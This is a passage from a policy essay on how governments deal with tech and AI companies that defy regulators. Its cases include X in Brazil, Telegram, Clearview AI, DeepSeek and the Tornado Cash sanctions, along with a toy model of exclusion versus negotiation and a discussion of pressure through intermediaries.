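### X in Brazil

In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which was surely big enough to count as too big to ban. Firstpost's *X back in Brazil* (2024) puts its active users in the country at 22 million. Moraes had ordered X to suspend accounts that the court said were spreading misinformation and plotting against federal agents. Elon Musk refused and closed the company's Brazilian office. On 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in Brazil (PPC Land). A panel of judges upheld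 the decision three days later (Currence, 2024).

X gave in within weeks. It suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5.2 million), though the court complained that X had sent the money to the wrong bank (EFF, 2024). Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

Musk still had money in Brazil after X closed its office there, and Moraes froze the accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines. X also had an audience worth returning to. Many Brazilians moved to Threads or Bluesky during the block, but neither attracted an audience close to X's, according to CBS News' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts ban on social media site X*.

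The block also harmed others. Moraes threatened Brazilians with fines of 50,000 reais a day for reaching X through a virtual private network, and Starlink was affected though it had no part in X's decisions about accounts. The United States later took X's side. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted that December, and President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of the court's orders to American platforms. A country with less trade to lose, or more fear of Washington, might have accepted fewer concessions from X.

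Complying in Brazil didn't make Musk more cooperative elsewhere. After the EU fined X in December 2025, he called for the EU to be "abolished", according to Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices*. In 2026 X was still fighting regulators in Europe over Grok.

### Telegram before and after the arrest

French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at Le Bourget airport near Paris on 24 August 2024. Investigators charged him on 12 counts over Telegram's refusal to cooperate with the authorities and over the drug dealing, child sexual abuse material and fraud that its lack of moderation had allegedly helped. After several days in custody, he was released on €5 million bail and ordered to report to the police twice a week and stay in France (RBC, *Прокурор рассказала о продолжении расследования дела Дурова во Франции*, 2026).

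Before the arrest, Telegram's privacy policy allowed it to give users' phone numbers and internet addresses to the authorities only in terrorism cases. In September 2024 Telegram extended this to other crimes. By its own count, it had met 14 requests from American authorities in the first nine months of 2024, covering 108 users. By the end of the year the total had reached 900, covering 2,253 users. In December Telegram joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps platforms detect known images of child abuse, after declining for years.

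Durov said that little had changed. He said Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018, and that requests from Europe rose because more authorities there had started sending them to the right address. He may be partly right, since police don't bother to send requests they expect to be ignored. But the new policy came within a month of his arrest, and the arrest very likely contributed to it.

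France lifted the last limits on Durov's travel in November 2025 without closing the case. In May 2026, the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said the investigation was continuing and gave no date for a trial. Investigators questioned him for more than six hours that July, and his lawyers said there was still no evidence to support the charges (Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026)).

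Durov became more cooperative with police requests but no less hostile to the French government. In May 2026 he urged the "free world" to stand by Musk and X against France, where prosecutors had turned a preliminary inquiry into a full judicial investigation. That case covers images of child abuse and deepfakes linked to Grok, among other things, according to *Telegram'ın kurucusu Durov, Fransa’nın özgür ifade platformlarını susturmaya çalıştığını öne sürdü* (Abay, 2026). Arresting a founder is also hard to repeat, because others who fear arrest can stay away from France.

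### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, is the only one of the four whose main product is AI. It has collected more than 60 billion images from the internet, which its customers search for a particular face. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that 190 of its 236 clients are police, federal investigative or military bodies.

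France fined Clearview AI €20 million in October 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in France. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the regulator added a €5.2 million penalty in April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. Italy and Greece had also each fined the company €20 million. In May 2024 the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million and issued four enforcement orders (Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024). These penalties total €95.7 million. They were still unpaid in October 2025, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025).

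An unpaid fine doesn't by itself prove defiance. Ireland's data protection regulator has levied about €4.5 billion on companies such as Meta and TikTok but had received barely €20 million of it by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and big companies use the time to appeal. Clearview, by contrast, didn't object to the Dutch decision and so lost the right to appeal.

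Clearview has little reason to pay the fine France imposed on it. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, responded that EU privacy law didn't apply to Clearview, which had neither customers nor offices in France (Fortune, 2024). The company had earlier claimed that it had never had a contract with an EU customer (IAPP, *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*). It still had no EU representative in 2026, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, whereas even DeepSeek has appointed one.

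In Britain, Clearview has at least gone to court. The Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. British data protection law applies to a foreign company that monitors people's behaviour. Clearview denies doing so, and argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law anyway. The charity Privacy International replies that only governments themselves can claim such an exemption (Rijo, 2026, in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Burt reports that Clearview also says having to delete the data could end its business. In Canada, the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld a similar order in February 2026 (Feltrin, 2026, in *Beyond BC*). Neither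 country can easily collect anything from a company in New York.

European authorities have therefore turned to Clearview's managers. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could hold them personally liable, NL Times reports. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. If prosecutors take it up, the managers might have to avoid Europe or risk arrest, as happened to Durov in France.

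Clearview has made concessions in the United States, its home country. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which promised a 23% stake in the company to the people whose faces it had collected. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and Clearview offered it because it did not have enough cash to pay them.

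### Why X and Telegram gave way and Clearview did not

The table sets out three conditions that separate these outcomes.

| Case | Did it want the market? | Could officials reach people or assets? | Could it meet the demand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in American cities | Yes, very much | Yes | Not an order to stop; licensing rules, yes | Defied the orders, later accepted new rules |
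| X in Brazil | Yes | Yes, through Starlink | Yes | Complied within weeks |
| Telegram in France | Probably, but France did not threaten to block it | Yes, its founder | Yes, mostly | Shared more data within months |
| Clearview in the EU | No, by its own account | No | Only by removing data central to its product | Ignored the fines |
| Clearview in Illinois | Yes, the wider US market | Yes | Yes | Settled |

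Clearview's two rows are the most useful comparison. The company settled where it had customers and assets, and ignored regulators where it had neither. Its managers were the same in both cases, so the company's character doesn't explain the difference.

These few famous cases can't show how much each condition matters, since X met all three and Clearview in the EU met none. Telegram's case suggests that a regulator doesn't have to threaten a firm's access to the market if it has power over the founder. DeepSeek settled in Italy but refused Berlin's more demanding request, so a regulator may not need power over anyone at the firm if its demand is easy enough to meet.

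Regulators should also be clear about what they want exclusion to achieve. If Clearview is telling the truth about its customers, Europe has kept the company's product off the European market, which was one aim of the orders. But Clearview, working from New York, can still collect Europeans' photographs, so the people in them are hardly better protected.

### Which lessons from armed groups apply to companies

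Greenhill and Major advise looking at what an actor can gain without a deal, which applies to companies at least as well as to rebels. Musk was far ruder about the Brazilian court than Clearview's founder was about the French regulator, but X complied because it had much more to lose.

Companies, like armed groups, also benefit from knowing what will end their exclusion. Moraes named three demands and lifted the block on X once it had met them, whereas the FARC stayed on the American terrorist list long after making peace. Phillips found that terrorist listings worked mainly in countries allied with the United States, and European regulators similarly need American help to collect Clearview's fines.

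Nilsson found that a peace settlement can hold among its signatories even if other groups stay out. Similarly, rules on transparency or copyright can do some good while a few developers ignore them, but a single developer can defeat a rule against the most dangerous capabilities.

Cunningham's finding that wars last longer when more groups can block a settlement applies only to voluntary agreements, but a parliament can pass an AI law that every developer opposes. Governments also have little reason to copy the American ban on advising listed terrorist groups, because helping a developer test its model for dangerous capabilities doesn't free up money for violence.

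The evidence on how designating armed groups affects their violence doesn't apply to AI developers. Nobody has counted the harm done with a developer's models as Phillips counted terrorist attacks, so officials can't infer from a fall in attacks whether designating a developer would make its models safer.

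## When does a working channel pay, and when does it reward defiance?

A court can enforce a company's promises, but officials have to guess whether a particular developer will keep them and how other developers will react when they see a government negotiating with a company that defied it. Supporters of exclusion expect the developer to break its promises and others to copy its defiance, while those who favor contact worry more about what goes wrong when governments and developers aren't talking.

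### The case for exclusion

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on China, calls DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China over infrastructure connected to a designated Chinese military company, and that its chatbot covertly alters answers to suit the Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. It thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and said that its staff used aliases and dozens of purchased accounts to hide what they were taking. It also found that DeepSeek's model appeared to run on Nvidia chips that cannot be sold to China without a licence.

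If the committee is right, a regulator has two reasons to doubt any promise from DeepSeek. A company that disguised itself to copy its rivals may well deceive officials too. And even an honest manager couldn't guarantee to keep data from the Chinese authorities, because the company doesn't make that decision. The committee recommended tighter export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models.

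A year later the House Select Committee on China extended the argument to the whole Chinese industry in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). It concluded that America and its allies still control the key supplies on which Chinese AI depends, so restrictions can still hurt. Its best example is the most advanced machines for printing chips, which the United States and the Netherlands have kept out of China since 2019, and China still can't make the smallest chips at scale. The committee also found that weak enforcement and limited penalties had failed to deter violations.

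Witnesses at a hearing that day agreed. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips increasingly push it to compete by illegitimate means. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared supplying China with cutting-edge AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

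Some of this evidence is weaker than the committee's language suggests. The committee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data passes to China Mobile, the military-listed company. The distillation charge relies heavily on American companies that compete with DeepSeek, although those companies also hold the account records. Copying a rival's model is also poor evidence of how a company will treat a regulator, and DeepSeek did put up the warnings it had promised Italy's competition authority.

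### The case for contact

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend unofficial meetings where experts from the United States, China and preferably other countries discuss catastrophic risks from AI. They single out those two countries because both lead in building powerful systems and, given their strained relations, are unlikely to share safety information otherwise. They think such meetings could help lead to formal agreements, as networks of experts seem to have done in nuclear arms control. Publishing a summary might also help keep the two sides from skipping a safety measure because each assumes the other will skip it.

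They also describe how such meetings could backfire. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, or leave more excited about its capabilities than worried about its dangers. Outsiders might accuse them of helping an adversary, which would damage the careers of the people most concerned about safety. Guest and his co-authors want organisers to forbid technical specifics, avoid discussion of military uses and invite people from third countries.

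Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries might agree. They read 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in the original languages and graded how far the positions overlapped. They found strong overlap on making AI reliable and on telling users how it works, moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on privacy. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations even during the Cold War.

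These grades fit DeepSeek's record in Europe. The company agreed to warn Italians that its answers may be unreliable, but it has not moved Europeans' data out of China. Cost may explain this just as well, since a warning is much cheaper than a data centre. The grades are also somewhat dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and most of the American quotations come from the executive branch, mainly from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. American and Chinese documents can also agree on a heading but differ on what to test. The American ones focus on whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, while Chinese evaluations focus more on forbidden content.

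Neither work is about a regulator dealing with a company that has refused to follow its rules. Scientists can discuss accidents without making concessions, but a regulator in a dispute usually has a concession to offer. The arguments for contact therefore apply better to exchanging information than to bargaining.

The two sides' aims can be compatible. The committee mainly wants to slow Chinese AI down, while supporters of dialogue want to make it safer, and a government can withhold chips and discuss accidents at the same time. Some supporters of cooperation even want exclusion as a penalty. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, for instance, suggests making market access conditional on compliance with global safety standards. The policies conflict when restrictions make a developer stop talking, or when talks convince other developers that defiance is rewarded.

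### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on these two effects. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer's models cause harm of *H* = 100 a year. Excluding the developer prevents a share *d* = 0.2 of that harm, because people can still get the models in other ways. If officials open a working channel instead, the developer promises changes that would prevent a share *r* = 0.6, and it keeps its promise with probability *p* = 0.5. There are *n* = 10 rivals that currently comply. Each stops complying with probability *q* because defiance seems to have been rewarded, and each that stops adds harm of *h* = 10.

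The channel is better than exclusion if

*prH* − *nqh* > *dH*.

Exclusion prevents 20. With *q* = 0.05, the channel prevents 30 through the developer's changes and loses 5 when rivals defect, for a net of 25, which is better than exclusion. With *q* = 0.15, it loses 15 to defections, and the net of 15 is worse than exclusion. The two policies tie at *q* = 0.10, when on average one of the ten rivals defects.

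Officials can also restrict the developer and keep talking to it. The restriction prevents 20 and leaves 80, of which the promised changes would prevent 60%, or 48. Rivals can see that the developer is being penalized, so suppose *q* falls to 0.01, which subtracts only 1 from the total. If *p′* is the chance that the developer cooperates while under restriction, the total is 20 + 48*p′* − 1. This exceeds the total for the channel alone at *q* = 0.05 if *p′* is above 0.125. A restriction could therefore cut the chance of cooperation from one in two to one in seven and still be worthwhile.

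| Policy | Calculation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Talk, *q* = 0.05 | 30 − 5 | 25 |
| Talk, *q* = 0.15 | 30 − 15 | 15 |
| Restrict and talk, *p′* = 0.1 | 20 + 4.8 − 1 | 23.8 |
| Restrict and talk, *p′* = 0.25 | 20 + 12 − 1 | 31 |

This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the mixed policy, because a developer will usually want the restriction lifted in return for its cooperation. If officials lift it once the developer complies, they prevent 60 rather than 68, and the total becomes 19 + 40*p′*, where *p′* is the chance of cooperation with the offer. The offer is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of cooperation by more than a fifth, for example from 0.25 to above 0.30. That seems likely for a developer that wants access to the market, but less likely for one that has no customers there.

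The result also depends on how well exclusion works. If exclusion prevented more than a quarter of the harm, it would do better than the pure channel even at *q* = 0.05. A government is more likely to prevent that much with a hosted chatbot than with open weights. With 30 rivals instead of 10, the loss is 15 even at *q* = 0.05, so the channel does worse than exclusion.

Nobody has measured *q* for AI developers. When Meta refused the EU code, most of its large American competitors signed anyway, which suggests that one refusal doesn't necessarily lead to many more. But they signed before they could see how the AI Office would treat Meta, so their decisions don't show how they would react to a lenient deal. The evidence on *p′* is slightly better, because DeepSeek in Korea and X in Southeast Asia, which both had users to win back, made changes while under restriction.

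### What the model leaves out

Yearly averages are a poor way to describe irreversible harm. If a developer breaks a promise about its chatbot, officials can limit the damage by excluding it the following year, but exclusion comes too late if the promise was about open weights. Averaging also makes a small chance of an engineered epidemic look like a modest loss every year. For dangers like that, officials need to see the safeguards tested before release, because a developer's promise to fix problems afterwards is worth very little.

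The model also omits any state that protects the developer. If China retaliated against an exclusion and did damage equivalent to 6, exclusion would be worth only 14, and the pure channel would be the better choice even at *q* = 0.15. But a protecting state can also overrule a developer's promises, which lowers *p*.

A channel may also give officials useful information even if the developer changes nothing. For example, DeepSeek could tell them what it plans to release next, which they can't learn by testing its published models.

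### What changes when they meet again

Each year is separate in the model, but officials can react to what a developer did last year. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and its conduct in the first year shows which. If officials keep talking to an honest developer and exclude a dishonest one, they prevent an average of 40 a year from then on, leaving rivals aside, compared with 30 if they keep talking regardless. The threat of exclusion might also persuade a dishonest developer to keep its word.

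Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, analysed this kind of relationship as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both lose if both try. His example is a factory and a pollution agency. For each of the four outcomes, he gives the yearly cut in pollution and the yearly cost to the firm. He based two of the outcomes loosely on real cases in California and made up the other two.

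| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Regardless of what the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets another 25 tons by enforcing every rule. If they deal with each other only once, they will probably end up with 75 tons at a cost to the firm of $3 million, though both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

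If the firm and the agency expect to meet again, evasion saves the firm $1 million once but costs it an extra $1 million in every later round in which the agency enforces strictly. On Scholz's figures, compliance pays if the firm thinks each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

Scholz concludes that an agency's strategy should be "at once vengeful and forgiving". The agency punishes evasion, then becomes flexible again once the firm complies. The strategy works only if the firm cares about future encounters and the agency has penalties that hurt.

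He also cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience with American price controls in the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20% of firms will obey any rule and about 5% will never obey. The other 75% will probably comply, but only if they believe the government will punish the 5%. This was an official's impression of other industries in wartime. If anything similar holds for AI, though, most developers are watching how governments treat the defiant ones, and *q* could easily be higher than 0.15.

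A developer that releases a new model every few months and wants access to a foreign market will deal with that market's regulators repeatedly. Clearview, which says it has no customers in the EU, has much less future business there to protect. Someone who modifies open weights under a pseudonym can start again under a new name.

Governments have often been bad at lifting penalties once the target changes its behavior, as the FARC found after it made peace. A developer that expects the penalty to continue whatever it does has no reason to change.

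### Responsive regulation and its tests

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) used similar reasoning in *Responsive Regulation* to recommend that regulators adopt an "enforcement pyramid". Regulators handle most cases at the base, through persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, they escalate to warnings, then to fines and prosecution, and at the top they can take away its licence. When the company improves, they come back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the tougher the penalties at the top, the less often a regulator will need them, because companies will take the polite requests seriously.

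*Responsive Regulation*, by Ayres and Braithwaite, describes a second pyramid for the rules themselves, which runs from self-regulation up to detailed government commands. One step between them is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government approves them and enforces them if the company fails to. The safety policies that AI companies already publish could become rules of this kind.

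The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act escalate in steps, much like the first pyramid. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, went from its first letter to DeepSeek to a block in two days, which left it few ways to escalate. The Berlin commissioner could ask DeepSeek politely but had little to threaten it with. Regulators may lack the sanctions at the top of the pyramid when a developer has no money or staff in Europe, and persuasion will be weaker as a result.

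Few studies have tested the theory directly. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) measured how businesses perceived a regulator's reactions during an investigation, including its reactions to their responses. They tested two versions of the theory. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator is tough on businesses that resist and lenient with those that cooperate. The "restorative justice" version puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm.

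The study found little sign that the regulator used tit for tat. Where it did, there was a little evidence that this improved firms' conduct, but none that it improved their attitudes. Restorative treatment was more clearly linked to better attitudes, but there was no evidence that it improved conduct. Because the regulator seldom used tit for tat, the study is a weak test of it. The study also relied on firms' own accounts of the regulator, and a firm that had already decided to comply may remember the investigators more kindly.

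In related work on the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that firms that saw it only as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. The minority of firms that saw it as both strong and fair did better in their conduct and attitudes. Both findings favour combining penalties with talks, although they can't show that a regulator can deliberately create an impression of strength and fairness.

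Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, observed and interviewed food inspectors and ran a survey. They found that inspectors handled similar cases in different styles and often couldn't use the style that suited the case. Businesses also tended to find inspectors more coercive than they meant to be. This misunderstanding could be worse with a foreign AI company, which may read an official letter in translation and suspect a political motive.

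There is also evidence that enforcement can make companies more forthcoming. Bright Law's *Self-policing regulation* summarises *Coerced Confessions*, a study of an American programme that offered companies lighter penalties for reporting their own violations of environmental law. Companies were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement and if the government gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This supports the model's mixed policy, in which pressure doesn't have to end cooperation.

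All these studies covered firms dealing with established regulators in their own countries, and such firms rarely claim that the law doesn't apply to them. The studies give some support to mixing firmness with fair treatment, but little guidance on how to start a conversation with a developer that denies a regulator's authority.

### Capture

Officials who talk regularly to a developer may start to see its problems from its point of view. They may also depend on it for technical knowledge and hesitate to impose a penalty that would end the meetings. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make capture and corruption easier.

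Their answer is "tripartism", which means giving citizens' groups a part in regulation so that someone outside the relationship can object to a bad deal. They add that some forms of capture can benefit the public, for example when a company talks a regulator out of a pointless rule. Tripartism is harder to arrange when talks involve security flaws or weapons, because officials can't share everything with an outside group. Excluding a developer doesn't remove the danger of capture either, because its competitors gain from the exclusion and have reason to lobby for it. Some of the committee's evidence against DeepSeek came from OpenAI.

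### Legitimacy

Supporters of exclusion fear that talks will make a defiant developer look respectable. Officials can limit this risk by avoiding publicity, but the regulator's legitimacy also matters. Gezelius hypothesises in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* that tit for tat is more likely to succeed when people morally support the law and accept its maker's authority. Otherwise they may see a penalty as unjust and resist more.

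On this view, a fine could backfire with a programmer who believes in uncensored models, or with a company that says a foreign law doesn't apply to it. Officials can explain the harm they want to prevent and start with a rule that the developer already half accepts. A rule against sexual images of children is a better start than one about copyright summaries. This is still a hypothesis, and money can matter more than moral conviction. For example, X complied with a Brazilian court that its owner openly despised.

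### Unfairness to companies that comply

Companies that followed the rules from the beginning have the best reason to complain about a channel. Suppose compliance costs €10 million a year (another invented figure). A company that holds out for two years and then accepts the same terms as everyone else has saved €20 million, and some of its rivals may hold out next time as a result.

A regulator can answer this complaint by leaving a defiant company worse off than if it had complied at the start. In this example, that means recovering at least €20 million through fines or other costs. The regulator can also reward compliant companies, as Scholz suggests, with fewer inspections and more patience over technical faults. Those companies then need fewer meetings with officials, which makes such meetings much less of a privilege.

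Italian regulators have done this only in part. The data protection authority fined OpenAI for its earlier conduct even after letting ChatGPT return, but the competition authority settled with DeepSeek without adding a penalty for the company's months of delay.

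## What can governments do when there is no one to talk to?

Italy's competition authority settled with DeepSeek, a company that could make promises and keep them. Like a settlement, designation requires a party the government can name, and that party will change its conduct only if it has something to lose and controls what the government objects to.

People who post altered open models under pseudonyms fail this test most clearly, because officials can't easily find them and the posters couldn't take back the copies anyway. The operator of an illegal image service controls the service and usually earns money from it, but may hide behind a shell company. A promise from that company is worth little if the owner can reopen the site under another name. Projects that train a model across volunteers' machines often have a website and named staff, but it isn't always clear that the staff control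 the model.

### How capable are these projects?

Anonymous modifiers start from weights that someone else has published, so their models can be about as capable as the best open ones, which are only months behind the frontier. "Nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, don't need models that advanced. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that they had a combined 18.5 million visitors a month.

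Models trained by volunteers are much weaker. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of the same name, the most capable one documented so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run, and at least 70 participants contributed. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). The paper reports that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023.

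Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, but enough to make it a general-purpose model under the European Commission's rule of thumb. Its open licence probably exempts its maker from most of the duties that come with that status. A second project, Pluralis-8B, falls below the threshold. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis-8B was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

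*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that these projects' computing power has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI still thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. For now, altered copies of published models are the more serious problem.

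Both volunteer projects also had somebody in charge, so officials who wanted to stop either run would have known whom to contact. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, relied on the internet company Cloudflare for storage and on a validator, a program that scores each contribution and selects which ones to include. Pluralis runs an "Authorizer" that admits participants and can bar them by not renewing their credentials.

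That may change. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet, and only the communities might end up with nobody in charge. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without ever assembling its full weights. In the Pluralis run, each contributor held only one part of the model, but the company's own services saved copies during training, so it could presumably put the parts together. A model that nobody can download would be easier to stop than open weights as long as someone controls admission to the network. If the operator gave up that control, each participant would hold only part of the model, and no one could be held responsible for all of it.

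### Sanctions on software: Tornado Cash

The American government has already tried to blacklist software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which makes the money hard to trace. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), barred Americans from dealing with it because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. OFAC replaced the designation with a revised one that November, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*.

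By then the developers could no longer have complied, because in 2020 they had held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that made at least 20 of the programs, including the pools, impossible to change.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over the designation. One had used the service to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. Willett (2024), the opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, depends mainly on the meaning of "property". The emergency powers law behind most American sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Owners can keep other people out, but nobody could keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, and even the North Korean hackers could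 still withdraw their money after the designation.

The Treasury replied that its regulations count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that someone who deposits money in a pool has only code on the other side. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. A service requires human effort, and he considered the code a tool for providing one. He left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could list, and he told Congress to change the law if it wanted to cover such technology.

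OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the Treasury then considered the users' lawsuit moot, while the users objected that the Treasury couldn't avoid a judgment by delisting Tornado Cash. In April the lower court declared the designation unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it.

Governments had more success against the people who wrote the code. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, and American prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. The Treasury kept Semenov on its sanctions list when it removed the software, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists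 Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

### Does the ruling protect published weights?

As with the pools, the developer of published weights can't recall them or choose who uses them. But no one can delete the pools from Ethereum, whereas a model host can delete its copy of the weights, though other copies may survive elsewhere. Someone also has to run the weights on a computer, and that person can be subject to the law.

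Weights may also have an owner. Willett accepted that copyrights are property, and many developers publish their models under licences that restrict their use. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. Even if it doesn't, a company such as DeepSeek has bank accounts and contracts that sanctions could block, so the ruling would protect at most the published files.

The ruling is also narrow. It binds federal courts in only three states and concerns sanctions law, so it does not directly affect procurement orders. However, the emergency powers law separately bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights qualify, but no court has decided whether they do.

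Whether sanctions can reach a decentralised network seems to depend mostly on whether anyone controls it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many groups running such networks keep some control over them, in which case the court's reasoning would not seem to apply. It probably would not apply to Pluralis's network either, because Pluralis can bar participants. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that programmers who keep the power to update their code may bring it back within reach of sanctions. If the same logic governed AI, developers would have a legal incentive to give up the power to fix dangerous faults.

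### Pressure through intermediaries

If officials can't reach a developer, they can turn to its *intermediaries*, the businesses it depends on to build a model or reach users. The US order covering products built on DeepSeek's technology already does this through contractors. Each kind of intermediary can see and stop only part of what a developer does.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
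|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Files, descriptions, download counts, accounts | Downloads from its own site | Earlier downloads; copies on other hosts |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, how much computing they use | Hosted services; large training runs | Often, what a customer's model produces; private hardware |
| App store | The app, its developer's account, reviews | New installations | Websites; apps that misdescribe themselves |
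| Payment firm | The merchant, sales, complaints | Card payments | Free models; cryptocurrency |
| Chip supplier | Large direct buyers | New sales of data-centre chips | Resale and rental; consumer cards; chips already sold |

Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, shows the power and limits of this pressure. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai and nearly all depicting women. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Its card processor dropped it anyway because it still allowed other sexual content, but the site stayed open. That July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had reposted them.

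Losing a hosting service can do more damage. Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed permanently in May 2025 after a service provider it didn't name cut it off. Service providers are often large and easy to find. Indicator reported that 62 of the 85 nudify sites it examined used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare.

App stores review the apps they sell, but they don't always enforce their own rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 nudify apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, although both companies already had rules against such apps. Apple removed 28 of them after the group and reporters contacted it, and Google suspended some in its store.

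Chip suppliers can help governments notice large diversions. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Volunteer projects are much harder to notice. Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight data-centre chips, so a full group needed only 160. Pluralis-8B used consumer cards that anyone can buy.

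Intermediaries and court cases can also reveal who runs a service. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, naming several companies and leaving room for 50 defendants he couldn't yet identify. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. So a shell company doesn't always protect its owner from legal action. But a site that is unavailable in California may still serve users elsewhere, who can make images of people living anywhere, including California.

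### An agreement without every country

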